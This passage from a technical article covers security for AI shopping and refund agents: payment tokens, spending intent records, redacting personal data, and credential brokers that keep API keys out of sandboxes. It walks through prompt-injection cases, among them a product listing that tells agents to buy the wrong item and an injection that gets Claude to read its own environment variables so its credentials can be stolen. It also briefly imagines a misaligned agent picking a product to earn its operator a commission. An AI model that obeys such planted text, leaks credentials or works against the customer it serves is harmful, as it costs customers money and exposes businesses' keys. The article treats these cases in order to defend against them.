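| Mastercard Agent Pay | An agentic token | Amount, merchant category, expiry | Mastercard | Passkey and a record of intent |
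| Google's AP2 | A signed mandate, used with a separate means of payment | Whatever the mandate specifies | Any party to the payment | Signature on an instruction or a basket |
| Stripe and OpenAI | A saved payment method, from which it creates a token for the seller | Seller, amount, optional expiry | Stripe | No signature or passkey in Stripe's guide to the token |

### Budgets that last longer than one purchase

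Limits on a single payment can't enforce a budget. PYMNTS's *EMVCo Proposes Intent Layer for Agentic Card Payments* gives the example of an agent that may spend $300 a month on groceries. Each purchase can be reasonable, with a valid credential and an honest merchant, but the fourth can still take the total over $300. Someone has to keep a running total, which is difficult if the agent shops with several merchants and pays through different companies.

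EMVCo (2026) published a draft framework for payments by AI agents on 1 September and asked for comments by the end of that month. It proposes "Intent Services", a shared system in which the parties to a payment could register what the customer authorised, look it up and update it as the agent spends money. Clinton Allen, who chairs EMVCo's task force on agent payments, notes that a customer may set limits in advance and be absent when the agent pays. Nobody has to adopt the draft, and EMVCo may later add standard ways to identify the agent and to mark a payment as made by an agent.

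A shared record would also hold sensitive data about what people plan to buy, so its operator would need to protect it almost as carefully as a vault. But some shared record seems necessary if customers are to give agents monthly budgets, because no single merchant can see a customer's other purchases and an agent can miscount its own spending.

### When an agent buys the wrong item

The kettle customer tells the shopping agent to buy a replacement from the same shop for no more than $100. The agent receives a payment token that works only at that shop, up to that amount, until midnight.

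The shop also lets outside sellers write their own product listings. One seller lists a $95 box of descaling powder and includes a paragraph telling AI agents that the manufacturer has discontinued the kettle and that the powder is the official replacement. The agent acts on this claim and orders the powder.

The payment goes through because the shop is the right one, the $95 charge is under the $100 limit, and the midnight deadline hasn't passed. A cryptogram would also be valid, because nobody altered the payment after the agent made it. The customer's passkey correctly shows that the customer approved the instruction to buy a kettle. Hiding the card number from the agent made no difference to this purchase.

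Some of the limits reduce the damage. The customer can't lose more than $100 on this token, and the agent can't use it to pay a website the attacker controls. The attacker has to sell through the shop, which presumably knows who the seller is and may be able to withhold the money. The expiry time prevents the agent from using the token again tomorrow but doesn't prevent today's order. A lower maximum would help a little. If the kettle costs $40, a $40 limit would block the $95 powder, but the seller could offer a smaller box for $39.

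Comparing the item with the instruction could catch the mistake. Cybersource's *Agentic Commerce Platform Developer Guide* gives the example of a customer who wants positively rated black running shoes for men in size 10.5, for up to $150, and says that Visa's system verifies that the agent acts in line with the customer's intent. The price limit is easy to check, but checking the rest requires reliable data about the basket and some judgement about whether the product fits the description. An ordinary request to approve a card payment identifies the merchant and the amount but doesn't list the goods. If the agent supplies the description of the basket and has mistaken powder for a kettle, it may report that it bought a kettle.

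The merchant is a better source for what is in the basket, although in this case the seller wrote a misleading listing. The strongest protection is to show the customer the final basket and require approval, as AP2's cart mandate does. Most people would notice a box of powder in place of a kettle, but they would be less likely to notice a slightly worse kettle at a slightly higher price, especially after approving dozens of correct orders. Having to approve every basket also removes much of the convenience of using an agent. Final approval seems worth the trouble for expensive or unusual purchases, but probably not for the weekly groceries.

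Even without an attacker, a misaligned agent could choose the powder to earn its operator a commission, and the payment would pass the same checks.

#### Who pays for the mistake

The simplest remedy is to return the powder. If the shop accepts the return, it refunds the customer, and someone pays for the postage. Shared payment tokens don't interfere with the refund, because Stripe handles refunds as if the customer had given the payment method directly to the seller.

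If the shop refuses, the dispute is hard to fit into the card system's usual categories. According to PYMNTS, card disputes today often depend on whether the cardholder authorised the transaction. The customer did authorise the agent to spend up to $100 at this shop, and the shop delivered what the agent ordered. The customer's best argument is that the permission covered only a kettle. A signed instruction would support that argument, which would fail if the customer had signed the basket.

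The payment networks have said more about how to record such mistakes than about who should pay for them. Mastercard says its data on the customer's intent gives the retailer an audit trail that may help avoid or resolve disputes. PYMNTS's *Visa Gives Developers New Tools to Accelerate Agentic Commerce*, which draws on an interview with Visa, discusses an agent that buys a blue bag instead of a black one. In that case, standardised data must show what happened so that issuers and merchants can divide the liability.

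That approach leaves out the company that runs the agent, although the agent made the mistake. Card disputes normally run between the customer's bank and the merchant's bank, and the agent's operator may not be a party to them. Unless the operator's contract with the customer promises compensation, the loss will probably fall on the customer if the merchant can show that the agent had permission to pay, and on the merchant if the customer's bank accepts that the purchase went beyond that permission. Customers and merchants can do little to make the agent harder to fool, and operators would have a stronger reason to prevent wrong purchases if they had to cover at least part of the loss.

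## Replacing sensitive data in what an agent reads

Besides card numbers, a shop can use stand-ins for the names, addresses, account numbers and sometimes medical details that its refund agent reads. Software replaces these before the model receives them. This is harder than replacing a credential because personal data can affect the agent's decision. For example, the agent may have to work out whether the person asking for a refund is the person who placed the order. A meaningless string works for the shop's API key because the agent only has to use the key, not reason about it.

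The main reason to replace sensitive data is that most models run on another company's servers, and that company may log or retain whatever the harness sends. An agent that has never received a customer's address also can't reveal it to a stranger.

### From message to refund

Suppose the customer writes:

> My name is Priya Nair and the kettle from order 58213 arrived broken on 3 March. I can't get to the post office because I'm recovering from a hip operation. Please refund me and confirm at priya.nair@example.com.

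The shop's software handles the message in four steps:

1. It searches the message for sensitive values. Pattern rules find values with a fixed format, such as email addresses, and a small trained model finds names and places.
2. It swaps each value for a typed stand-in, which shows what kind of value it replaces, and records the pair in a table that stays with the shop. The model reads "My name is [NAME_1]" and "confirm at [EMAIL_1]".
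3. The model checks the returns policy, requests a refund for order 58213 and writes a confirmation to [EMAIL_1] that begins "Dear [NAME_1]".
4. Before the confirmation leaves, the harness looks up both stand-ins and puts the real values back.

The fourth step needs rules about where real values may go. Anthropic's *Code execution with MCP* describes an agent that copies customers' contact details from a spreadsheet into a sales database. The real details never enter the model's context, and the operator can set fixed rules for where they may flow. In *mcp pvp*, a small open-source package, a sample rule restores an email address only in the "to" field of the tool that sends email. If an injected instruction told the agent to paste a customer's email address into the body of a message, the recipient would see only the stand-in.

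The software also has to replace sensitive data in whatever the agent's tools return. When the agent looks up order 58213, the shop's database may send back the customer's name, street address and phone number, including details that weren't in the original message.

### How much still gets through

The method can only hide what the detector finds. *LLM-Redactor* (Agyemang, Kponyo and colleagues, 2026) compared eight ways to keep sensitive text from a model's provider, using 1,300 invented prompts containing 4,014 sensitive details. It tested four in full: answering with a small local model, replacing values with typed stand-ins, having a local model rephrase the prompt, and randomly swapping words for similar ones. It included only partial demonstrations or simulations of the other four, which rely on secure hardware, computing on encrypted text, or splitting the work between computers.

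The table shows the percentage of sensitive details that reached the provider, either whole or as a fragment of at least four characters. Each column adds one measure to those before it.

| Type of prompt | Pattern rules | + name detection | + rephrasing | + local answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Personal data | 81.2 | 15.3 | 13.9 | 0.6 |
| Settings files with credentials | 52.1 | 31.8 | 31.6 | 6.4 |
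| Company code | 90.5 | 58.5 | 55.8 | 31.3 |
| Indirect descriptions of people | 100 | 95.0 | 94.1 | 43.6 |

The 0.6% is low mainly because the small local model answered 94% of the personal-data prompts, so those never left the computer. The prompts that did leave held about 6.3% of the sensitive details, and roughly a tenth of those details got through, so replacement and rephrasing performed about as well as they had without local answers. A shop that needs a stronger model for most of its messages should expect something closer to 14% than to 0.6%.

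Rephrasing added about two seconds to each request and hid little additional sensitive data. Adding a pattern for the format of a company's employee numbers involved far less overhead and cut the leak rate for those numbers from 79.8% to zero.

Customer-service conversations are closer to the refund example. In *Anonymous-by-Construction*, Albanese, Ronco and D'Ippolito (2026) tested several detectors on more than 10,000 of them, all with invented personal details. Presidio, a free Microsoft tool that Agyemang and colleagues also used, removed 56% of the details, and Google's commercial service removed 65%. Their own method, which uses a local language model to rewrite each message, removed 99%. However, they instruct the model to replace every number, including dates. If it changed the price of the kettle, a refund agent could not reliably apply a $50 limit.

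Results also vary greatly with the type of text. OpenAI reports that its Privacy Filter, a small model that can run on a user's computer, finds 98% of the personal data in a standard benchmark. In independent tests, Uppala (2026), in *OpenAI Privacy Filter*, measured 84% on English customer-support text and 49% on English financial text. Uppala counted a value as found only if the filter marked exactly where it started and ended, so some values counted as missed would still have been mostly hidden. This strict scoring probably explains part of the gap with OpenAI's figure, since Uppala measured only 85% on examples from the same benchmark.

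*Veil-Then-Reveal* (Elmahallawy, Shaaban and Carroll, 2026) reports a similar difference for a single method, which leaked 2.9% of personal values in one collection of documents and 27.0% in a collection of 664 user prompts. A published detection rate is therefore a poor guide to how well a detector will work on a particular shop's messages, and the shop should test it on a sample of its own.

Detectors also mark text that isn't personal data. On the customer-support text, more than half of what Privacy Filter marked didn't match a real item of personal data under Uppala's scoring. In OpenAI's demonstration, the filter hides the date of a product launch. If it hid "3 March" in the kettle message, the agent couldn't check whether the customer had complained in time.

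### Recognising someone without a name

Even a detector that found every name and email address would leave the mention of the hip operation in the kettle message. Privacy Filter looks for eight kinds of value, including names, addresses, dates and account numbers, but has no category for health.

A combination of ordinary details can also identify a person. In an example from *A Case Study on the Impact of Anonymization Along the RAG Pipeline* (2026), Presidio hides a writer's name and home state but leaves the words "famous novelist and editor" and her birthplace, Lorain, from which many readers would guess Toni Morrison.

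Language models with web search can make such guesses in bulk. Wen and Li (2026), in *AgentDoxx*, generated 822 interviews from public information about real people who had identified themselves on Reddit, and asked models to name each person. They selected 143 interviews in which at least one of 12 model set-ups had named the right person, and masked the names and other standard identifiers with Presidio. After masking, at least one set-up still named the right person in 85.3% of these interviews, and the set-ups' average success rate fell only from 75.1% to 62.0%.

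These figures overstate the danger for most customers. Everyone in the study had described themselves publicly online, and the sample excluded people no model had identified. An interview about someone's work also contains far more clues than a product complaint. But support conversations can be long too, and a customer who mentions an unusual job, a small town and a recent operation may be easy to identify.

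Replacing identifying facts with plausible false ones protects identity better than removing names. When Wen and Li did this, the models' average success at identifying the person fell to 34.2%. Some models treated the contradictions as transcription errors and still named the right person. Also, an agent that has to act on the facts can't work with false ones unless the software can restore all the originals.

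### Linking one record to another

Within a conversation, the same value should always get the same stand-in. Otherwise the model couldn't match a complaint about a kettle to the person who bought it. But if the stand-in stays the same across conversations, anyone who collects those conversations can build a profile of the customer, as a thief can with a multi-use payment token. If one message reveals who [NAME_417] is, it also reveals who sent every other message from that customer.

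AOL made this mistake in 2006, when it published its users' searches with a number in place of each username. The number tied together everything a person had searched for, and reporters soon traced one of the users. Wen and Li also cite research showing that a few purchases are enough to single out one person in card records without names.

Elmahallawy and colleagues reduce the risk by changing the stand-ins for every session. For names, their software picks a realistic substitute from a long list of invented ones. Slightly simplified, the choice is:

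*s* = *L*[*F*(*k*, *v*) mod *n*]

Here *v* is the real name, *L* is the list, *n* is its length, and *k* is a secret key for the current session. *F* is a keyed function like the one that produces a payment cryptogram. The same name gives the same substitute throughout a session, but the next session's key will almost always give a different one. If two customers would get the same substitute, the software repeats the calculation with a different counter until it finds an unused one.

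Changing a customer's stand-in doesn't remove other details that link messages. Two messages about order 58213 clearly belong together, even if the customer has a different stand-in in each. Changing stand-ins also hides patterns the shop may want to see, such as a customer who has reported five broken kettles this month. The shop's own software can count earlier claims and give the agent the total.

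### How much replacement harms the agent's work

The damage to task performance depends heavily on what the stand-in preserves. *SlotGuard* (Xia and Park, 2026) tested four models on 200 invented workflow tasks involving data such as file locations and credentials. The models completed 93.5% to 100% of the tasks with the real values, 2.5% with generic labels, and 20.5% to 38.5% with typed labels. With the paper's own stand-ins, which keep useful structure such as a file's extension, they completed 89.5% to 100%. The tasks suit that design because a model can do little with a file if it can't tell the file's type, whereas a refund confirmation depends much less on the form of the customer's name.

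Being able to restore values matters as much as their form. In *Protecting Private Values in Tool-Using LLM Agents via Recoverable Context Projection*, Li, Cai and colleagues (2026) tested agents that write small programs to query hospital records. Without protection, private values reached the model's provider in 78.5% of trials. Permanently masking the values almost stopped the leaks, but only 45% of the programs ran successfully with one model and 59% with another.

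With stand-ins that the local software could restore, these figures rose to 88% and 92%, and private values leaked in at most 1% of trials. This worked only when the software replaced just the sensitive part of each field. When it replaced whole fields, the model also lost the surrounding instructions, and success was barely higher than with permanent masking.

Albanese and colleagues found a similar benefit in customer service. They asked a model questions about 50 conversations, and the answers depended on details such as a customer's name or email address. The model answered 26% correctly when one method had deleted the sensitive words, and between 93% and 96% when the team's method had replaced them with restorable substitutes.

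Replacing sensitive data often hurts performance only slightly on tasks that don't depend on personal details. Deußer, Hahnbück and colleagues tested five models from 2024 on eleven benchmarks, both with the original text and with numbered labels replacing names and places (*On the Impact of Anonymization on the Performance of Large Language Models*, 2026). With the labels, scores on school science, common sense and following instructions typically fell by less than five percentage points, but scores on answering questions from supplied documents fell by 22 to 47 points. Telling the model about the replacement didn't help. The larger drop is worrying for a refund agent, which spends much of its time reading orders and policies.

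Replacing sensitive data occasionally improves an agent's answers. *RAGAL* (2026) describes a technical-support assistant at a government agency that learned from old support tickets. After the developers replaced usernames and codes in the tickets, the assistant gave better answers because it stopped copying a previous customer's details into them. In a later test, it still revealed a technician's full name because the developers' list covered only usernames.

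One compromise is to hide only what the task doesn't need. In *PII-Bench* (2025), hiding all personal data gave a perfect privacy score of 1.00 but a usefulness score of 0.52. Leaving in the details relevant to each question lowered privacy to 0.83 and raised usefulness to 0.89. This approach seems a good default for the refund agent, but someone has to decide in advance which details each task needs.

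### Which refund tasks still work

| Task | What the model needs | Does it work with stand-ins? |
|---|---|---|
| Refund the original card | A reference to the payment | Yes |
| Write to the customer | A place for the name and address | Yes, if the harness restores them |
| Check the returns period | The time between two dates | Yes, if all dates move together |
| Compare the sender's name with the order | Whether the names match | Partly, since "P. Nair" and "Priya Nair" may get different stand-ins |
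| Spot a mistyped account number | The digits | No |

As with payment tokens, the refund itself needs no card number.

Replacement dates remain usable if the software shifts every date by the same number of days. If the kettle arrived on day *a* and the customer complained on day *b*, shifting both by *x* days leaves the interval at *b* − *a*. Elmahallawy and colleagues tested this on 97 documents with two dates each. When they encrypted each date separately, the model never calculated a correct date from them. With a shared shift, it was right in 97.9% of cases. The software must also shift the date the model uses as today's, or the model may calculate that a recent delivery happened years ago.

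Account numbers are harder. Suppose the customer asks for the refund to go to bank account 60471835, but the shop's records show 60478135. A person would notice the two swapped digits and suspect a typing error. The model receives only [ACCOUNT_1] and [ACCOUNT_2], which show that the numbers differ but not whether the difference is a typing error or a completely different account, which might belong to a thief.

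Realistic substitutes can be even more misleading. In Elmahallawy and colleagues' main test, only 8.5% of the substitute card numbers passed the Luhn check, close to the 10% expected by chance. A model that checked the rest would report errors the customer never made.

Typing errors can also make the detector miss sensitive data. *SurrogateShield* (Jathanna, 2026) describes a privacy tool that treats a 16-digit number as a card only if it passes the Luhn check, to avoid confusing cards with parcel-tracking codes. But a card number with one wrong digit always fails the check. Unless another rule catches it, the number will go to the model's provider with 15 of its 16 digits correct. Anyone who suspected a single wrong digit would have only 16 valid card numbers to try, one for each position.

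The shop can avoid most of this by checking the digits with ordinary software before replacing them. The software can report to the model that [ACCOUNT_1] and [ACCOUNT_2] differ by two swapped digits, and the agent can ask the customer to confirm the number. This works only for checks a developer thought of in advance. For an unexpected problem with the number itself, the shop has to show the model the real digits or pass the case to an employee.

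## How a credential broker works

The refund agent may need to compare a customer's bank account numbers, but it never needs to see the shop's API key. A credential broker can therefore handle the key for it.

### One refund request

Suppose the agent has checked order 58213 and wants to refund the $40 kettle. The shop's API key is in a vault outside the sandbox. Programs usually look for such a key in an environment variable, a named setting that the operating system passes to them. Inside the sandbox, that variable contains only a placeholder. The agent sends this request, slightly simplified:

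```
POST /refunds
Host: api.paymentcompany.example
Authorization: Bearer placeholder-refunds-01

{"order": "58213", "amount": 40.00}
```

The payment company receives this one:

```
POST /refunds
Host: api.paymentcompany.example
Authorization: Bearer live-8Kq2vX0dTz71mW4c

{"order": "58213", "amount": 40.00}
```

Only the Authorization header has changed. On the way, the broker:

1. identifies the agent, either from a credential that belongs to the agent's session or from the placeholder itself;
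2. checks that the destination is on the list of hosts that may receive this key;
3. fetches the key from the vault;
4. puts the key in place of the placeholder, or adds the whole header if the agent left it out;
5. sends the request to the payment company over an encrypted connection;
6. passes the reply back, so the agent learns that the refund went through.

If the agent copies the placeholder into a log, a script or its memory, an outsider who finds the copy can't use it at the payment company. The shop can also replace the key by changing one entry in the vault, so it has less reason to leave a leaked key active.

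Without the destination check, an attacker could get the agent to send the placeholder to the attacker's own server, and the broker would deliver the real key there. Anthropic's *Authenticate with vaults* describes a system in which a host that isn't on the key's list receives the placeholder unchanged.

Some brokers don't need a placeholder. In a tutorial from ZenML, which makes software for running AI workflows, the agent requests a page from an internal wiki without sending a credential. The proxy recognises the wiki's hostname and adds the Authorization header, and the wiki accepts the request.

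Many programs refuse to start without a key, so sending nothing doesn't always work. Docker's *Credentials* describes setting the key's variable to a fixed string such as `proxy-managed`, so the program finds a value. If the program also checks the key's format, the user can choose a placeholder that matches it. *Building Managed Agents That Use GitHub Without Exposing Your Token* (2026) uses the same method with Google's Gemini API. A dummy value satisfies the login check in GitHub's command-line program, and a proxy replaces it with the real access token in requests to GitHub.

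The placeholder can be a fixed string if the broker chooses the key by destination. If the shop has two accounts with the same payment company, the destination doesn't show which key to use, so each key needs its own placeholder. terok, a tool for running coding agents, records a project, a task and a provider for every placeholder, so its broker can look up all three from the string the agent sends.

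### Why the broker has to open encrypted traffic

Requests to an API normally travel over TLS, the encryption used by HTTPS websites. TLS hides the headers and body from everyone between the two ends and lets the receiving end detect changes. A proxy that only relays the encrypted data can usually see which host the agent is contacting, but it can't find or replace a placeholder in the Authorization header.

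Such a relay can still block unwanted sites. Anthropic uses one by default in its coding agent's sandbox, but warns that code inside may be able to disguise its real destination because the proxy relies on the hostname the code supplies. The company recommends a proxy that decrypts the traffic where this risk matters.

A credential broker has to decrypt the agent's traffic. It ends the agent's encrypted connection, edits the request and sends it to the payment company over a second encrypted connection. TLS is designed to prevent strangers from doing this by having the agent's software check for a certificate proving that it has reached the payment company. The operator therefore sets up the sandbox to trust certificates that the broker issues, including one in the payment company's name.

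Some programs let the user change the address they send requests to, so the agent can call the broker directly. For example, terok's broker listens at an address on the same machine and uses TLS only for the connection to the real service.

With either method, the agent can no longer check the payment company's certificate, so the broker has to. A broker that skipped this check could give the shop's key to an impostor. The broker can also read everything that passes through it, including customers' addresses and order details, so it needs at least as much protection as the vault.

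Opening the traffic doesn't help with services that never receive the key itself. Amazon's cloud service AWS, for example, expects a signature that the caller computes from a secret key *k* and the request *r*:

*s* = *F*(*k*, *r*)

The signature on an AWS request resembles the cryptogram in a card payment. If the sandbox has only a placeholder *p*, the agent's software computes the signature *F*(*p*, *r*), which AWS will reject. The broker can't fix the request by replacing *p* with *k*, because neither appears in it. It would have to compute the signature itself, using code specific to each signing method.

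Anthropic and OpenAI both exclude this case from their placeholder systems. OpenAI suggests keeping the key in the developer's own application and giving the agent a tool that performs the operation there. The refund agent, for example, could have a "refund order" tool that takes an order number and an amount.

### Three ways to deliver a credential

*Credential Broker for Agents (CB4A)* (Hartman, 2026) compares adding the key to every request with two other ways to run a broker. It is an Internet-Draft, a working paper that anyone can submit to the Internet Engineering Task Force, which writes many of the internet's technical standards. Hartman, who works at the SANS Institute, a security training organisation, submitted it as an individual proposal in March 2026.

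The draft was due to expire on 30 September 2026, and Hartman doesn't appear to have published a successor. *Credential Delegation Protocol for AI Agents in Multi-System Environments* (Sweeney, 2026) proposed a related protocol in July, but it is a separate project.

| Method | What the agent holds | Which services it suits | What a leaked copy is worth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proxy every call | No real credential | Almost any | Nothing at the target service |
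| Issue a short-lived access token | A real credential that lasts seconds or minutes | Those that can issue one | Use until it expires |
| Hand over the long-lived key and schedule its revocation | The real key | Any that can revoke keys | Use until revocation succeeds |

Hartman recommends short-lived access tokens wherever the target service supports them. The broker uses the long-lived key to get the token, and the agent then calls the service directly. AWS, Google Cloud, Azure and GitHub all support this.

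Hartman discourages handing over the long-lived key, because it keeps working indefinitely if the revocation fails. The method is also awkward for a shop that uses one key for everything, since revoking that key after the kettle refund would cut off every other program that uses it. The broker would need a new key for each task. If the payment company lets software easily create and cancel keys, the result is close to a short-lived access token.

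#### The case for short-lived access tokens

A proxy lengthens the path of every request, and if the proxy fails, all brokered work stops. Hartman also notes that it must support the format of every service it handles and can become a bottleneck at high volume. With access tokens, the broker only has to act when the agent needs a new one, and it doesn't have to decrypt the agent's traffic because the agent sends a credential that the service already accepts.

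Expiry also disables forgotten copies of a credential, which can otherwise keep working for years. In Hartman's example, an access token for posting a message to a workplace chat lasts 60 seconds. A copy left in an old log would have expired long before anyone searched the log.

Issuing access tokens has a smaller reliability advantage over using a proxy than Hartman's comparison suggests. Hartman lists the proxy as a single point of failure and says issuing tokens has none, but also requires the broker to issue nothing when its own parts are down. The agent can't renew an old token, so if the broker fails, an agent with a 60-second token can work for at most another minute.

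#### The case against

The agent holds a working credential, which brokering is supposed to prevent. Only the proxy keeps real credentials from the agent, though Hartman writes in the overview that the agent never holds them. A hijacked agent can send its access token to an attacker, and a script making ten requests a second could request 600 refunds in a minute.

How much the attacker can do depends on how narrowly the target service can restrict an access token. GitHub can limit a token to particular repositories. A payment company might let a token make refunds but be unable to limit it to one order, and some services issue only long-lived keys. Cancelling an access token early isn't fully reliable, because a service may keep relying on a stored decision to accept it.

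To guard against theft, Hartman makes the access token a sender-constrained credential, using a standard called DPoP (Demonstrating Proof of Possession). The agent generates a public and private key pair and gives the public key to the broker, which links the access token to it. The agent signs every request with the private key, and the service checks the signature. Someone who copies only the access token from a log can't use it.

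DPoP is much less helpful against an attacker who controls the agent. The agent keeps both the access token and the private key in memory, so the attacker may be able to copy them. If not, the attacker can have the agent sign the requests. Hartman states that brokers must use DPoP to prevent the reuse of stolen access tokens, but leaves it out of the smallest version of the system. Agents in that version receive ordinary bearer credentials, although short-lived ones.

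The target service also has to support DPoP. Where it doesn't, Hartman's draft falls back on a proxy that checks the agent's signature and then attaches the real credential. Operators who follow the draft may use the proxy much more often than its status as a fallback suggests.

Hartman wants the network to block direct connections to brokered services, because a compromised agent won't follow a rule to use the broker. This creates a further tension, because in the recommended method the agent connects to the service directly. The two are compatible if software on the network checks each access token before letting the request through, as Hartman suggests. But that software has to read the Authorization header, so the operator must decrypt the traffic after all.

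The proxy seems the better choice for the refund agent. The shop makes few refunds, so a small delay hardly matters, and the shop's key can be used to move a lot of money. The case for short-lived access tokens is stronger for a coding agent that downloads large files from cloud storage.

An operator can also combine the two methods. When Claude, Anthropic's model, uses a company's AWS or Google Cloud account, Anthropic's Agent Proxy obtains a temporary credential and keeps it outside the sandbox. The agent has no credential to leak, and anyone who broke into the proxy would get one that soon expires. This takes more effort than either method alone, but it is probably worthwhile for powerful cloud accounts.

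### Separating the decision from the delivery

Hartman separates deciding whether the agent should get a credential from delivering it. The policy decision point makes the decision and never has access to a credential. The credential delivery point can use the vault, but it acts only on approvals that the policy decision point has signed.

In the kettle example, the refund agent sends a signed request that names the payment company, the action, the order and how long it needs access. The decision component confirms the agent's identity with SPIRE, existing software that checks which machine and process a request comes from and then issues a certificate, valid for an hour by default. The component also compares the request with the operator's rules and the agent's usual behaviour. It can approve the request, refuse it, narrow the permissions or pass it to a person.

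The delivery component then takes the long-lived key from the vault, obtains the access token and erases its own copy of the key. Hartman keeps the record of these events where neither component can access it.

The form also has a field for the agent's reason, such as "customer received a broken kettle". The decision component must ignore this field because a hijacked agent can write a convincing reason. Hartman keeps it only to help investigators afterwards. Ignoring the reason seems right, though it means the component can't tell a refund for a broken kettle from a refund for an undamaged one.

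Because the components are separate, a flaw in the decision component doesn't directly expose any keys. That component is easier to attack than the delivery component because it has to process whatever the agents send. But an attacker who controlled both the decision component and an agent could approve that agent's requests, and the delivery component would accept the signatures.

The separation gives less protection if an attacker takes over the delivery component. That component can reach the vault, so the attacker may be able to take keys without anyone's approval. Hartman calls this the most critical threat in the design and accepts that a key must be in the component's memory while it obtains an access token. It would help if the vault itself limited which keys the component may read and how often.

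The main risk of a broker is that attackers could steal the keys it holds, so moving keys out of agents improves security only if the broker is safer. An incident that Hartman uses to argue for brokers also illustrates this risk. In March 2026, attackers put a credential stealer into published packages of LiteLLM, a program that companies use to route requests to AI providers. LiteLLM holds the API keys for those providers, so it already did part of a broker's job. Hartman cites an estimate that the wider campaign took over 300 gigabytes of compressed credentials and affected about 500,000 corporate identities.

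### Anthropic's Managed Agents

Managed Agents is Anthropic's hosted service for agents that work on long tasks. *Scaling Managed Agents* explains that Anthropic first put the harness, the session's log, the code that Claude wrote and the credentials in one container, an isolated package of software. To steal the credentials, an attacker only had to use a prompt injection to get Claude to read its own environment variables. The attacker could then start new sessions without the original restrictions and give them work.

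Anthropic then moved the harness and the log out of the container. The sandbox is now another tool that the harness can start, call and replace. Credentials stay out of the sandbox in one of two ways, depending on what the agent needs to reach.

#### Access to code

For Git, the standard program for tracking changes to code, the operator supplies an access token together with the repository. Anthropic uses the token to copy the repository into the sandbox before the agent starts. The agent can then fetch and send changes with ordinary Git commands without ever handling the token.

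Anthropic's original explanation is not entirely clear about where that access token is stored. Anthropic says it wires the token into the "local git remote", the saved address Git uses to fetch and send changes. A common way to do this is to write the token into the address itself. Git then stores the token as plain text in the repository's folder, where any program in the sandbox could read it.

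*Managed Agents*, a more recent reference file in Anthropic's *Claude API skill*, describes a safer arrangement in which the access token never enters the container. Git traffic goes through a proxy on Anthropic's side, which adds the token after the request has left the container. Anthropic's current setup guide, *Accessing GitHub*, explains how to supply the token and replace it during a session, but not where it is kept. The reference file is probably correct, since it is the most explicit account and fits Anthropic's stated aim.

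An agent can use the access token that comes with the repository to send a bug fix to GitHub. To open a pull request, which asks the project's maintainers to accept the change, it needs a second credential from the vault.

#### Access to other services

For most other services, the agent uses MCP tools. When Claude calls a tool, the call goes to a proxy along with an access token that identifies the session. The proxy finds the matching credential in the vault and uses it to call the service. The harness never has the credential, so it can't save the credential in the conversation history.

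Each vault normally belongs to one end user, and the operator attaches it when a session starts. An agent working for one customer therefore doesn't get another customer's credentials by default. But if several agents work in the same session, the vault's credentials apply to all of them.

Anthropic later added placeholders for command-line programs and direct API calls, which work much as in the kettle refund. The operator can list up to 16 hosts for each key, according to Anthropic's *Credentials*, and can choose whether the proxy looks for the placeholder in headers, the body or both. By default, it looks in both. Anthropic describes headers alone as the narrower setting, because agents often build the body from the material they are handling. A header-only default would have been more cautious, since most services read API keys from a header.

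#### Why Anthropic didn't rely on narrow permissions

Anthropic objects to giving the agent a credential with very limited permissions instead, because this relies on an assumption about what Claude can't do with it, and such assumptions become less safe as Claude becomes more capable. For example, a developer might give an agent read access to an internal wiki without realising that an old page contains the password to a more important system.

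This is a good reason to hide credentials, but it applies to the proxy too. If Claude could find an unexpected use for a limited access token, it could probably do much the same by sending requests through a proxy that adds the token. Hiding the token mainly prevents an attacker from using it elsewhere, without Anthropic's controls. Narrow permissions still limit what the agent can do through the proxy, and Anthropic tells operators in its GitHub guide to grant only the minimum required.

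### Other ways to keep credentials out of the sandbox

OpenAI's system for hosted agents is very similar. Code in the sandbox reads a placeholder from an environment variable, and a proxy replaces it with the real key when a request leaves the sandbox. The operator lists the hosts the sandbox may connect to and, separately, the hosts the proxy may send the key to. The refund agent can then check a delivery on a courier's website, and the proxy won't send the shop's payment key there.

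OpenAI is stricter than Anthropic in some respects. Its second list accepts only exact hostnames, while Anthropic also allows patterns that cover every subdomain of a site. OpenAI tells developers to put the placeholder in a header, and its proxy supplies keys only over HTTPS.

Anthropic handles key replacement better than OpenAI. If the shop changes its key in Anthropic's vault, running sessions pick up the new one without a restart, whereas an OpenAI sandbox keeps using the old key until the operator starts a new session. OpenAI also warns that deleting a key from the vault neither cancels it with the company that issued it nor stops a session already using it. An operator who suspects a leak should therefore first cancel the key with the payment company.

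#### Sandboxes on other companies' computers

Some companies want to run the agent's code in sandboxes on their own machines or with another provider. Requests then leave from a network that the model's developer doesn't control, so the developer's proxy can't edit them. OpenAI's placeholders don't work in these sandboxes. Anthropic tells operators they can run their own proxy to get the same result.

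A sandbox provider can also act as the broker. Anthropic's *New in Claude Managed Agents* describes sandboxes from Vercel, a cloud hosting company, whose firewall adds credentials at the edge of the network, so they never enter the sandbox. Cloudflare, a network provider, offers a similar service and lets customers inspect, redirect or change outgoing requests. In both cases the model still runs at Anthropic, but Anthropic no longer has to hold the keys to the services the agent uses.

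#### A value that names a credential

The programming language Turn instead uses a type of value called an Identity, which names a credential without containing it (Kizito, 2026). A refund program might request an Identity called "stripe". If the program displays it, only `<identity stripe>` appears.

When the program passes the Identity to a function that makes web requests, the host, which is the software that runs Turn programs, reads the real credential from an environment variable and adds the Authorization header. The credential never becomes a value in the program, so if malicious instructions in an email cause the model to print every variable it can access, the credential won't be among them.

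A placeholder is ordinary text, so an agent can paste it into an email or save it to a file. In Turn, a program can use an Identity to make requests, but it can't convert the Identity to text, write it to a data file or give it to a tool that displays output. The program therefore can't pass that ability to an outsider by copying a string.

Turn's protection depends on the agent staying inside the language. The real credential is in the environment of the process that runs the program, so an attacker who breaks out of Turn may find it there. Turn also has a function that reads environment variables. The function requires its own Identity, but none of Kizito's four tests of credential secrecy covers reading a credential this way. A broker on a separate machine would avoid both problems.

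Turn also requires developers to rewrite their agents, whereas placeholders work with many existing programs, so most operators will probably prefer placeholders. But the two can work together. The variable that Turn's host reads could contain a placeholder, which a broker outside the machine would replace.

### How well the comparison with payments holds

| In payments | In brokering | Main difference |
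|---|---|---|
| Card number | API key, password or access token | A card number is mainly useful for payments, while a key may also allow someone to read or delete data |
| Payment token | Placeholder | A network token can carry its own limits on merchant and channel, while a placeholder usually has only a list of hosts |
| Vault | Vault | Very little |
| Merchant | Agent and its sandbox | A merchant's software makes a few fixed kinds of request, while an agent chooses its requests after reading other people's text |
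| Payment processor | Broker and target service | A processor can find the card and handle the payment itself, while a broker sends the key to another company |

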